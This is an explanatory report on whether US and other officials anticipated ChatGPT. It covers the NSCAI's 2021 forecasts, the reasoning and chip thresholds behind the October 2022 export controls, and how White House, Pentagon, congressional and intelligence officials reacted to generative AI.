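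The commission wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of potential adversaries in chips and to revive chipmaking at home, according to the chapter summaries in *The Final Report*. A generation is roughly one step towards smaller, more efficient circuits. At the end of 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was starting volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation, while China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had reached about the equivalent of 5 nanometres. TSMC's 3-nanometre generation comes between them, so the lead was about two generations. But the lead was mostly Taiwan's, and the commission had warned that depending on factories in Asia left the United States open to coercion or disruption. From October 2022, Washington used export controls to protect the lead.

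The commissioners came closest to foreseeing ChatGPT in two passages of the draft. In a table of current uses of AI, they noted that language systems could answer questions, write meaningful text and produce computer code from a description in words. In the discussion of teamwork, they wrote that researchers were developing systems to summarise complex material and hold human-like conversations. Together, these passages describe much of what ChatGPT does, but the commissioners did not connect them or suggest that a single program might soon do all of it for anyone with a web browser. Their example of what better language systems might bring was real-time translation for obscure languages.

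The commission also misjudged how quickly people would adopt AI. Adoption was "a slog even after the science is settled", NSCAI wrote, because engineers had to clean up data, adapt software to old equipment and overcome resistance inside organisations. Jassy likewise said that "you can't just flip a switch", FedScoop reported. This was a fair description of large institutions, especially the government. But chatbot users can skip nearly all of that work by typing a question in plain English, so hundreds of millions of people started using language models while many organisations were still running pilot projects.

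Whether the forecast about general AI was right depends on what the commissioners meant. If they meant full AGI, "decades" means 2041 at the earliest, so it is too early to judge. But the draft refers to "more general" AI, and lists the missing abilities as learning without labelled examples, transferring skills between tasks and reasoning with common sense. If they meant AI with those abilities, the forecast was badly wrong. Large language models made substantial progress on all three within about two years, although they still make mistakes that few people would.

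Other advisers to Congress soon took a very different view. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. ChatGPT had been public for two years by then, so this commission didn't need secret knowledge to reach its view either.

The 2025 target was also a goal. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that the Defense Department and the intelligence community were to become "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* made the same demand. The commission defined the Pentagon's target as having the foundations for widespread use of AI in place. The Pentagon came fairly close to that loose standard. It created a chief digital and AI office in 2022, and in December 2025 it opened a website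 through which about three million staff could use a commercial chatbot. These steps fall far short of the military the commission had in mind, which would use AI in its logistics, planning and weapons. There is too little public information to judge how close the intelligence agencies came.

The commission warned that the United States could lose its military-technical superiority to China within the next decade, VentureBeat reported. That forecast runs until 2031. Schmidt and other leaders of the commission estimated that China was only a few years from surpassing the United States in technical capabilities, according to FedScoop. Five years later, American companies still build the most capable models, though Chinese companies are close behind and compete strongly in models that anyone can download.

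### What the commissioners have said since

No commissioner seems to have published an account of what the report missed. The closest substitute is a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded. According to AI Today (2025), he brought the team he had led at the commission with him. *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, which discusses OpenAI's o1 model and so dates from September 2024 or later, calls scaling a "megatrend". It predicts that models will grow in scale and capability as AI becomes more general, and that new methods will combine with large language models. This is a considerable change from the 2021 draft, although the paper doesn't present it as a correction. The change followed public releases, which gave outsiders the same reasons to change their minds.

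In fairness to the commissioners, Congress asked them how the government should adopt AI, and nobody asked them to predict what products OpenAI would sell. They also warned that forecasting was difficult, and NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* acknowledged how much about AI remained to be discovered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, has similarly written that policymakers have trouble planning around AI's limits because those limits keep changing.

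This is a good defence for failing to predict ChatGPT, but a weaker one for the rest of the forecast, because the law that created the commission required it to examine "the future evolution of AI", according to the preface to the NSCAI report. In the draft, NSCAI based its assessment partly on a projection of how the technology would develop, and called the AI revolution "not a strategic surprise" because people could anticipate how research would turn into applications. The commissioners had read the right paper within months of its publication, but they used it mostly to show how far AI had come. Gwern Branwen, who had no security clearance or staff, had already used it to argue that larger models would go much further.

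Congress has since asked the Pentagon about general AI directly. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in December on a bill to create a steering committee for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for the committee's findings. It requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part and allows a classified annex.

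## The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from many of the tools for making its own. OpenAI released ChatGPT 54 days later. The rule was an export control, a legal limit on selling specified goods to specified countries, whereas the National Security Commission on AI had only given advice. The rule cost American companies sales and risked Chinese retaliation, so it is the strongest evidence that some officials took AI's progress seriously before most of the public did.

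### The group that arrived in 2021

The rule began with a handful of White House staff, according to the adviser Ben Buchanan. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, from late 2025, he named Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. They came to the White House in 2021 convinced that AI would matter a great deal for national security and that progress in AI depended on computing power. Buchanan said he could not prove either claim at the time.

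Few people in Washington were thinking about AI, because COVID-19, Afghanistan and then Ukraine occupied them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, listened to the group, but other departments also had to agree, which took until 2022. In one meeting a colleague addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice. Buchanan thinks some of the delay was reasonable. The policy would stop Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips and was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, from selling its best products to a country of 1.4 billion people.

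The officials differed in how sure they were that the scaling laws would hold. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that some colleagues were certain, while he thought it a strong possibility but not guaranteed. They all supported the controls because they expected the policy to be worthwhile either way, so an official could back the rule without expecting AI to advance as fast as it did.

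Sullivan announced the aim on 16 September 2022, at a conference of Eric Schmidt's think tank, the SCSP. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*) in certain foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He rejected the earlier practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead, a margin close to the one Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021.

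In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said the speech reflected the administration's conviction, even before ChatGPT, that AI would "transform basically everything" and that compute was central to it. He was recalling this more than three years later, and the claim is too vague to test. The speech has a known date, but it shows only what Sullivan wanted to do about chips.

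The rule that followed was a compromise, so its severity is a poor measure of what any one official believed. Buchanan wanted the most aggressive version available. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he also had to weigh Chinese retaliation, the interests of allies and companies, and disagreements inside the government. Before acting, he and his colleagues had considered that China might cut off rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. China's eventual response was milder and included limits on exports of the metals gallium and germanium.

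Anyone who followed the business news could see the government's interest in AI chips before the speech, and three months before ChatGPT. On 31 August 2022 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell two of its chips, the A100 and the newer H100, to China, and that this might cost it about $400 million in sales that quarter. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 7 October, refers to a series of recent restrictions on particular companies, covering chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications".

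### How the rule defined an advanced chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met the thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect speed. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

Processing performance depends on the length of the numbers that a chip is handling. A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, but the results are less precise. To put different chips on one scale, the bureau multiplied the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits, and set the threshold at

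bits × trillions of operations per second = 4,800.

If a chip can work with several lengths of number, the highest result counts. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia advertised 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, which came out in 2020, and 125 trillion for the V100, which came out in 2017. Their scores are

A100: 16 × 312 = 4,992

V100: 16 × 125 = 2,000.

Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips other than its working memory. A large model is too big to train on one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results. A chip with slow connections is idle for much of its time. The bureau set this threshold at 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions together.

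| | Threshold | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance (bits × trillions of operations per second) | 4,800 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Interconnect speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Licence needed for China? | | Yes | No |

The A100 exceeds the performance threshold by 4% and exactly meets the interconnect threshold, so the bureau evidently set the thresholds to cover a chip that was already on sale. The V100 falls well short of both, so most Chinese laboratories could still buy the kind of chip OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the model that had impressed the commission in 2021.

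The rule makes more sense as an attempt to limit what came next. A fixed threshold does little harm at first, when the best permitted chips are only slightly behind the best chips on sale, but the harm grows as chips improve and developers need more of them. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that this was the thesis all along, and that a good Chinese model in early 2025 did not surprise him. The thesis assumed that developers would keep needing much more compute. That assumption is the closest the rule comes to a forecast about AI, and it was correct. It is less clear whether the policy has worked, since Mallaby put Chinese models only three to six months behind American ones in 2026.

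The bureau also tried to stop China from making equivalent chips or getting them from foreign manufacturers. It restricted sales to Chinese factories that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or the more advanced kinds of memory, and Americans needed a licence to help those factories. The chip limits also applied to foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology, including TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

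The interconnect threshold turned out to be a mistake. Because the controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could keep the A100's processing performance, slow its connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sell it in China as the A800, which it announced within about a month. A slowed version of the H100, the H800, followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model that made it famous around the start of 2025. Sullivan later conceded to ChinaTalk that the interconnect criterion "didn't make sense", and the bureau dropped it in October 2023.

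Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, in hindsight, he would have acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip's processors, and would have used the 2023 criteria from the start. Both men describe officials who had the right general idea and learned the details as they went. That would be surprising if a secret programme had already shown them how frontier AI would develop.

### Old reasons and a new target

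The bureau justified the rule mostly by citing weapons and repression. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming, and track its own citizens. The bureau mentioned AI as a means to these ends and noted that China intended to lead the world in it by 2030. It did not cite language models, scaling laws or AGI as reasons for the rule.

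Buchanan says this was deliberate and honest. He told ChinaTalk that officials justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that "everything in that justification is completely true". In his view, the policy was sound whether or not AGI was coming. He says people could likewise support the CHIPS Act, through which Congress provided about $52 billion for American chipmaking in August 2022, simply because they worried about depending on foreign factories.

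The rule can therefore look like one more step in an existing policy, and there is a good deal of evidence for this reading:

- The bureau tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on its blacklist. It had added four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China was using in nuclear weapons work, and others in 2019 and 2021 over their military ties.
- The bureau controlled foreign-made chips with a legal device from 2020. The first Trump administration had reasoned that since TSMC needed American technology, Washington could forbid it to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. McGuire says the Biden administration took the same logic and applied it to certain chips for the whole of China.
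- The first Trump administration had also kept China from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sullivan told The Wire China that his own controls carried this approach forward.

The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* traces the policy further back, to the Cold War practice of keeping advanced technology from America's enemies. The blacklist of 28 entities also fits this reading. It named supercomputing centres and companies known for surveillance technology, such as SenseTime and Megvii. It did not include Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent, which were building large language models, although the chip limits applied to them too.

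But the older policy doesn't explain the way the bureau measured chips. Weapons designers generally need 64-bit numbers for their simulations, because small errors build up over a long calculation. The bureau used 64-bit performance in its definition of a supercomputer, a machine capable of 100 million billion such operations per second in a space of 41,600 cubic feet, or roughly a room 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling. AI developers can usually manage with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertised at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the A100, which gives a score of

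64 × 19.5 = 1,248,

about a quarter of the threshold. The A100 needed a licence only because it was so fast at the short-number arithmetic that AI uses.

Whoever designed the threshold was therefore targeting AI chips, even if the controls also had other aims. The wording of the press release also suggests this. Neither the threshold nor the wording shows that officials had chatbots in mind, because the same chips are also useful for facial recognition and analyzing satellite images. But together they support Buchanan's account that the group cared about compute for AI and chose a justification that colleagues who cared only about weapons could accept.

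For the controls on chipmaking equipment, the bureau cited an "urgent need" to counter China and avoided a procedure that would have required public comment first. It may have done so because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile. Sullivan says that companies did stockpile equipment while governments were still working out later controls. This explanation is simpler than the idea that officials knew of ChatGPT in advance and rushed to finish before its release. Buchanan also says the work began in 2021, which counts against a last-minute rush.

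### Where the conviction came from

Mallaby told McGuire that acting before ChatGPT showed "quite some foresight". He argued that the administration had acted on the scaling laws when people inside the AI laboratories believed in them but many people outside did not. This is a fair description of opinion at the time, since officials who expected rapid progress disagreed with Steinhardt's forecasters and most of the researchers they could have consulted.

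However, they did not need inside information to do it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020. He called the scaling-laws paper probably the strongest technical signal and said GPT-3 provided more evidence. In the summer of 2020, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans should shift their attention from data to computing power in the competition over AI. He was then an academic at Georgetown University, and he brought this view to the White House when he joined it. He says he has never worked for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

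His account is credible partly because he cites papers that anyone could download. A former official who wanted to seem well informed would be more likely to hint at secrets. His article, published before he joined the administration, also supports his account.

Khan had already made the case for the policy in public. In April 2020 he and Alexander Mann, also at Georgetown, published *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*. They argued that leading AI developers needed specialised, cutting-edge chips, because older ones could cost many times more to do the same work, and that the United States and a few allies controlled the supply chain, which gave them an opportunity to use export controls. In March 2021 the national security commission recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. By the time the group was arguing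 its case inside the government, a careful reader could have put together most of the policy from public documents.

At least one reader outside the government also understood the rule quickly. Gregory Allen, who had recently left the Pentagon's AI office for a Washington think tank, published an analysis titled *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* four days after the announcement.

Officials may also have had some private information. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that senior people from the AI laboratories could present their models' capabilities and their worries to him and his colleagues, but he did not say when these meetings began. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the rule, so a briefing that summer could have covered a model far ahead of anything on the market. No public record shows that one took place. A briefing may have made officials more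 determined, but it cannot explain a conviction that Buchanan had published two years earlier.

In Sullivan's view, officials give secret material too much weight because it seems special, but in technology they really find out what is going on from unclassified information.

The rule therefore meets only one of the two conditions for anticipation. It is a dated and expensive action, and some of the officials who wrote it clearly expected compute to become more important. But informed outsiders could have expected the same, since Buchanan and Khan did before they became officials. Joining the government gave them the power to act on that expectation. The rule also had little to do with the other things people learned from ChatGPT's release, such as how useful a chatbot would be or how many people would want one.

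### The Situation Room exercise

Officials also discussed AGI in 2022. The Verge reports that Sullivan organized a planning exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might go. Officials considered how the government would respond to possibilities that included trade wars, real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. The details and results are classified.

Sullivan had earlier described the meetings in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025). Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other to see how the race might unfold. According to TIME, the purpose was to prepare for the possibility of AGI.

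Neither article gives the month of the meetings. If they took place in December, they came after ChatGPT's release and might have been a response to it. An earlier date would be stronger evidence of foresight, because several departments would have been planning for AGI when many researchers still thought it was decades away. Only the classified record or a fuller account by someone who was there could settle the date.

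Even an early date wouldn't show that the officials expected AGI soon, because governments plan for many things they hope or believe won't happen. In the autumn of 2022 the same White House ran exercises on a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine. According to Sullivan, intelligence officials had put the chance of an attack at 50% if the Russian lines collapsed catastrophically. The exercises were a sensible precaution, and the attack never came. No comparable estimate for AGI has become public.

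Outsiders were running similar exercises without classified information. TIME's article opens with a session of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams representing governments and companies race to build AGI. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, and two colleagues had described such games in a 2020 paper. The idea of rehearsing a race to AGI was therefore not new, though the Situation Room version had more powerful players, who may have drawn on classified intelligence about China.

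Sullivan told The Verge that the officials' scenarios assumed the United States would keep its export controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip well above the 2022 limits, in return for 25% of the revenue. Sullivan said that leaving out the possibility that the United States would relax its controls was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

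## How US officials reacted to ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff did not expect many people to use ChatGPT when the company released it on 30 November 2022. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a journalistic account from a year later, which says that many employees who had not worked on the chatbot didn't notice its release. Some who did bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days. In January 2023 executives told Fortune that the demand had surprised them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* (2023). MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cited estimates of 100 million users that month.

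No inside source could have told the government how popular ChatGPT would be, because nobody at OpenAI knew. Even an official with full access to the company's internal documents in November 2022 would have come away with a forecast of demand at least ten times too low.

ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, and developers could already pay to use closely related models through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI also had a much better model that it had not released.

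### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, dates the end of the model's training to August 2022. *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, describes six months of further work to make the model's answers more factual and its safeguards harder to get around. It also reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's staff therefore already had a far stronger model when the public began using ChatGPT.

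Some people outside OpenAI saw GPT-4 before the public did. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting experts to look for dangerous behaviour in the model, and it eventually engaged more than 50. It describes them as researchers and industry professionals with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risks. It doesn't mention government officials, though people who work on nuclear risks often know some. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, later wrote that OpenAI had shown him its model answering biology exam questions in September 2022.

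The earliest known preview for officials came in January 2023. Sam Altman "previewed GPT-4" at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, organised by the Aspen Institute, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). It is unclear whether he demonstrated the model or only described it. Either way, six to ten weeks before GPT-4's release, some lawmakers received information that OpenAI had not made public.

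The GPT-4 preview did give lawmakers early knowledge of a frontier model, but it is a modest example. ChatGPT was already famous, and nobody has published a record of what the lawmakers concluded. Their lead over the public was also shorter than GPT-4's release date suggests, because in February Microsoft began letting people use a new version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4, although it did not confirm this until March.

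Altman also told policymakers in January that OpenAI was on the path to AGI, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023). The company had already been publicly promising to build AGI for years.

No public record shows that anyone in the executive branch saw GPT-4 before the breakfast, though Jake Sullivan could have seen it at one of his undated meetings with AI laboratories.

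When OpenAI released GPT-4, it disclosed less than it had about GPT-3. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. People who used scaling laws to estimate what the next model would need no longer had some of the most useful published figures. Officials lacked them too, at least until the Biden administration introduced reporting requirements that October.

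### What outsiders knew by mid-December

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covered ChatGPT in its newsletter on 15 December 2022, two weeks after the launch. Buchanan and Khan had both worked at CSET before joining the White House.

The newsletter identified the underlying model as a version of GPT-3.5 and referred readers to its coverage earlier that year of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training based on people's judgements of a model's answers. It reported that ChatGPT could write essays and debug code, that some users had found ways around its safeguards, and that it appeared to have the biases common to large language models. It also said that industry insiders expected GPT-4 "as soon as 2023".

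So a congressional aide who subscribed would have known weeks before the Aspen breakfast that a stronger model was probably coming soon. Altman could add details about what it did.

In the same issue, CSET summarised the main AI provisions of the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 8 December. The bill required agencies to list their uses of AI, the Pentagon to choose projects that might benefit from it, and Cyber Command to write a five-year plan for using it. None of the provisions that CSET described was about language models. Negotiators in Congress had done most of their work on the bill before ChatGPT appeared, so the provisions are a fair sample of their priorities before the public became interested.

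### The Pentagon's technologists

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the Pentagon's computer network. On 25 January 2023 its chief technology officer, Stephen Wallace, said the agency was adding generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, to its technology watch list. According to DefenseScoop's *DISA to add generative AI like ChatGPT to tech watch list* (2023), DISA sorts the technologies on the list by whether it is monitoring, planning for, prototyping or deploying them. Wallace placed generative AI in the planning category. He imagined staff asking a chatbot about standard procedures instead of searching through documents.

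Wallace called the ability to generate content "pretty interesting", but GPT-3 had demonstrated that ability in 2020. DISA's earlier technology watch lists had included 5G and quantum-resistant cryptography, which later became important to military networks, according to C4ISRNET's *Generative AI like viral ChatGPT lands on DISA technology watch list* (2023). If DISA had expected language models to matter, it could have listed them well before January 2023, so the timing suggests that it was responding to ChatGPT's popularity. In November it put AI first on its next list and named large language models, MeriTalk reported.

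DISA buys and runs technology, however, and is not a research laboratory. Its list says little about what the Pentagon's AI specialists knew.

Craig Martell, one of those specialists, had run machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox, led AI teams at LinkedIn and taught at the Naval Postgraduate School before he became the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in 2022. On 3 May 2023 he told a conference in Baltimore that generative AI left him "scared to death". His reasons, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023), concerned ChatGPT rather than any secret system. He said ChatGPT writes so fluently that people believe it when it is wrong, which makes it a "perfect tool for disinformation", and that the Pentagon lacked tools to detect such material.

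Martell worried about what would happen as people adopted the models, and he thought people overestimated them. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that he told the software vendors in the room that AI tools for labelling data "just don't work" and that human experts had to do the job. OpenAI had warned about automated disinformation in 2019, so someone outside government could easily have shared his main fear.

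Martell's colleagues were more enthusiastic. The day before, DISA's director, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, opened his speech with an AI clone of his own voice. He called generative AI one of the most disruptive technologies in a very long time, and later told reporters that he wasn't scared of it. Wallace said DISA might use it for data labelling, the same task Martell dismissed. These officials could have disagreed even if they held the same secret information, but their remarks are what one would expect from people who had all recently tried the same commercial products.

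### President Biden and his advisers

On 4 April 2023 a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen. Could be," he replied, according to Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023).

Biden's aides showed him ChatGPT at around the same time. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* dates the demonstration to early April. A Wired interview with Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, reproduced by Ben's Bites, puts it in March. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief about it and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also used an image generator to make a picture of Biden's dog behind the president's desk.

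Prabhakar told Wired that Biden's response was "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She said he already knew about AI but had not experienced it directly. His reaction, about four months after the launch, is the clearest case in the public record of surprise at the capability itself. Biden was entitled to see any government secret, so if a classified programme had already built something comparable, someone would probably have told him. But presidents delegate most technical subjects, and Sullivan's staff had been working on compute since 2021 without the president needing to know what a chatbot could do.

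Biden's staff were also reacting to ChatGPT's popularity. Diamond reports that the surge of interest in it turned AI from a minor concern at the White House into a central one. People who had advised the White House told him they had worried that it was paying too little attention to AI, and a member of the government's AI advisory committee described a "wake-up call". By the spring, senior officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week. This was partly due to Jeff Zients, who knew the technology industry well and became chief of staff in February. Several people credited him with speeding up the work.

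The White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the same month as the chip controls. It was mainly about the harm that automated systems can do to individuals, for example through surveillance or biased decisions about jobs and loans. So the domestic policy staff were thinking seriously about AI that autumn, but they were preparing for different problems from the ones ChatGPT would bring.

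On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) listed Sullivan, Zients, Prabhakar and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, among those present. That day the administration announced $140 million for seven research institutes and said that leading developers would let the public test their models, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023).

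Biden briefly joined the meeting and told the executives, "I hope you can educate us". The remark is weak evidence of ignorance, because hosts say such things to guests out of politeness. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* quotes him as asking what would best protect society and help the technology advance, not what the models could do.

Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, was more specific a few weeks later. In CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*, she said "there's much we don't know about these technologies" and that the companies building them "know them best". Her statements are better evidence than most officials' because she was the NSA's director of cybersecurity until early 2021 and would have been a natural person to consult about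 any secret language model there.

Neuberger also said that the government had given leading AI companies classified briefings on cybersecurity, including on protecting the companies from hackers. She wanted the companies to tell the government more about AI itself, including what data they had used to train their systems.

### Congress asks for lessons

Members of Congress, with a few exceptions, began with less technical knowledge than the White House. Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, had ChatGPT write the first paragraph of a January 2023 opinion piece calling for regulation. In May, more than five months after ChatGPT became free for anyone to try, he co-hosted a dinner at which Altman demonstrated it to 60 House members. Altman asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, who told The New York Times that the result drew chuckles and raised eyebrows.

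House Speaker Kevin McCarthy took members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course and promised more briefings until everyone was up to speed, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023). In the Senate, Chuck Schumer organised briefings and forums over the summer and autumn, according to *Rise of the chatbot* (Washington Examiner, 2023).

In mid-May Altman briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks. The committee is his most interesting audience because its members oversee the intelligence agencies and regularly receive secret briefings from them. The agencies may also have briefed the senators on AI, but the senators evidently thought a company executive could tell them something useful.

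In July the full Senate had its first classified briefing on AI and national security, according to Wikipedia's *Craig H. Martell*. Martell and Prabhakar spoke, along with the director of national intelligence, the deputy secretary of defense and the head of the agency that analyses satellite images. Their remarks are still secret. They may have revealed capabilities that the public had not seen, or discussed foreign threats and military plans, which are classified for reasons unrelated to a model's capabilities.

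### The claim that spies had generative AI in 2019

*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, May 2024) seems to contradict all this. It describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl traffickers. The Defense Intelligence Agency had hired Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley firm, to search unclassified data for companies and people in the trade. The firm's software found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts working alone, and 400% more people. According to Bajak, the software also used generative AI to summarize the evidence for possible criminal cases.

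The headline is stronger than the evidence behind it. Officials publicised the operation's results, but Bajak presents its use of generative AI as previously unreported. He doesn't name the model, cite a contract or quote any of the summaries. Brian Drake, who coordinated the project for the agency, told him that the work would have been impossible without artificial intelligence, but that term covers more than software that generates text. Without a dated record, the account doesn't show what the agency had in 2019.

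Bajak writes that Rhombus later used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. Most people don't use that term for forecasting a war, so the firm may also have applied a fashionable label to several kinds of machine learning.

The claim about the summaries may well be true. If so, the agency was an early customer for technology that outsiders could read about, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and other researchers were publishing programs that could summarise documents. That would be to the agency's credit, but it would not mean that anyone there expected a general-purpose chatbot three years later.

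The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has a better-documented claim to foresight. In 2019 it announced Semantic Forensics, a programme to detect fake text, images, audio and video. Its staff had clearly recognised that machine-made text could become a problem. But the announcement was public, and it came several months after OpenAI's warning.

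The intelligence agencies also seem to have acted like customers later. In September 2023 the CIA said it would soon offer its own chatbot to analysts across the intelligence community. Bajak reports that the chatbot, Osiris, runs on several commercial models and uses only unclassified information. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, told him it was "still early days" and that the agency was trying all the major models because they kept overtaking one another. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, asked industry to propose a new kind of model for its work because existing ones lacked enough geographic knowledge.

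Mulchandani wouldn't say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks, and most of the agencies' experiments are secret. An agency could in principle buy commercial models for routine work while hiding a better one. But building that model would require many chips and scarce engineers, and there is no public evidence of such a project.

### What specialists below them knew

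Most of these reactions come from senior people, who deal with many subjects and often learn about a technology last. A president can be amazed by something that a junior analyst has used for years, which is a serious reason not to read much into the Oval Office demonstration. There is good evidence for this from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked in the White House science office until the summer of 2022. He told Diamond that people who followed AI already knew about the concerns that ChatGPT spread to everyone else. DARPA's programme managers and the officials behind the chip controls fit his description.

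But he was describing knowledge that specialists inside and outside government shared. That expertise helps explain why some officials were less surprised than their bosses, even without a secret source. The popular belief would require the specialists to have known something that CSET's readers could not have learned. The only documented possible example from this period is Altman's preview of GPT-4, which he gave to members of Congress.

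People who handle the most sensitive material got some AI tools later than the public did. Microsoft announced a version of GPT-4 for top-secret networks in May 2024, and it still needed accreditation before analysts could use it for classified work. By then, anyone who paid $20 a month had been able to use GPT-4 for almost 14 months.

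## What European, British and Chinese officials had written before ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out, the European Union was drafting a general AI law, Britain had a national AI strategy, and China had signed new rules on AI-generated content five days earlier. The United States had no general AI law. Officials could not change these texts retroactively, so comparing them with what the same governments wrote in 2023 gives a fair idea of what they had missed. A hurried rewrite suggests surprise but doesn't prove it, because governments also rewrite laws for political reasons.

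### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), which became known as the AI Act. For example, software that ranks job applicants was high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter was minimal-risk and would face no new ones.

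This scheme is hard to apply to a model that has no specific use, such as GPT-3, which had been public for eleven months by then. The Commission barely dealt with such models. One passage that touches on them concerns outside suppliers of software, data and pre-trained models, according to a law firm's analysis, Clifford Chance's *The future of AI regulation in Europe and its global impact* (2021). The Commission did want chatbot makers to tell people that they were talking to a machine, so its staff had thought about chatbots and decided that a notice was enough.

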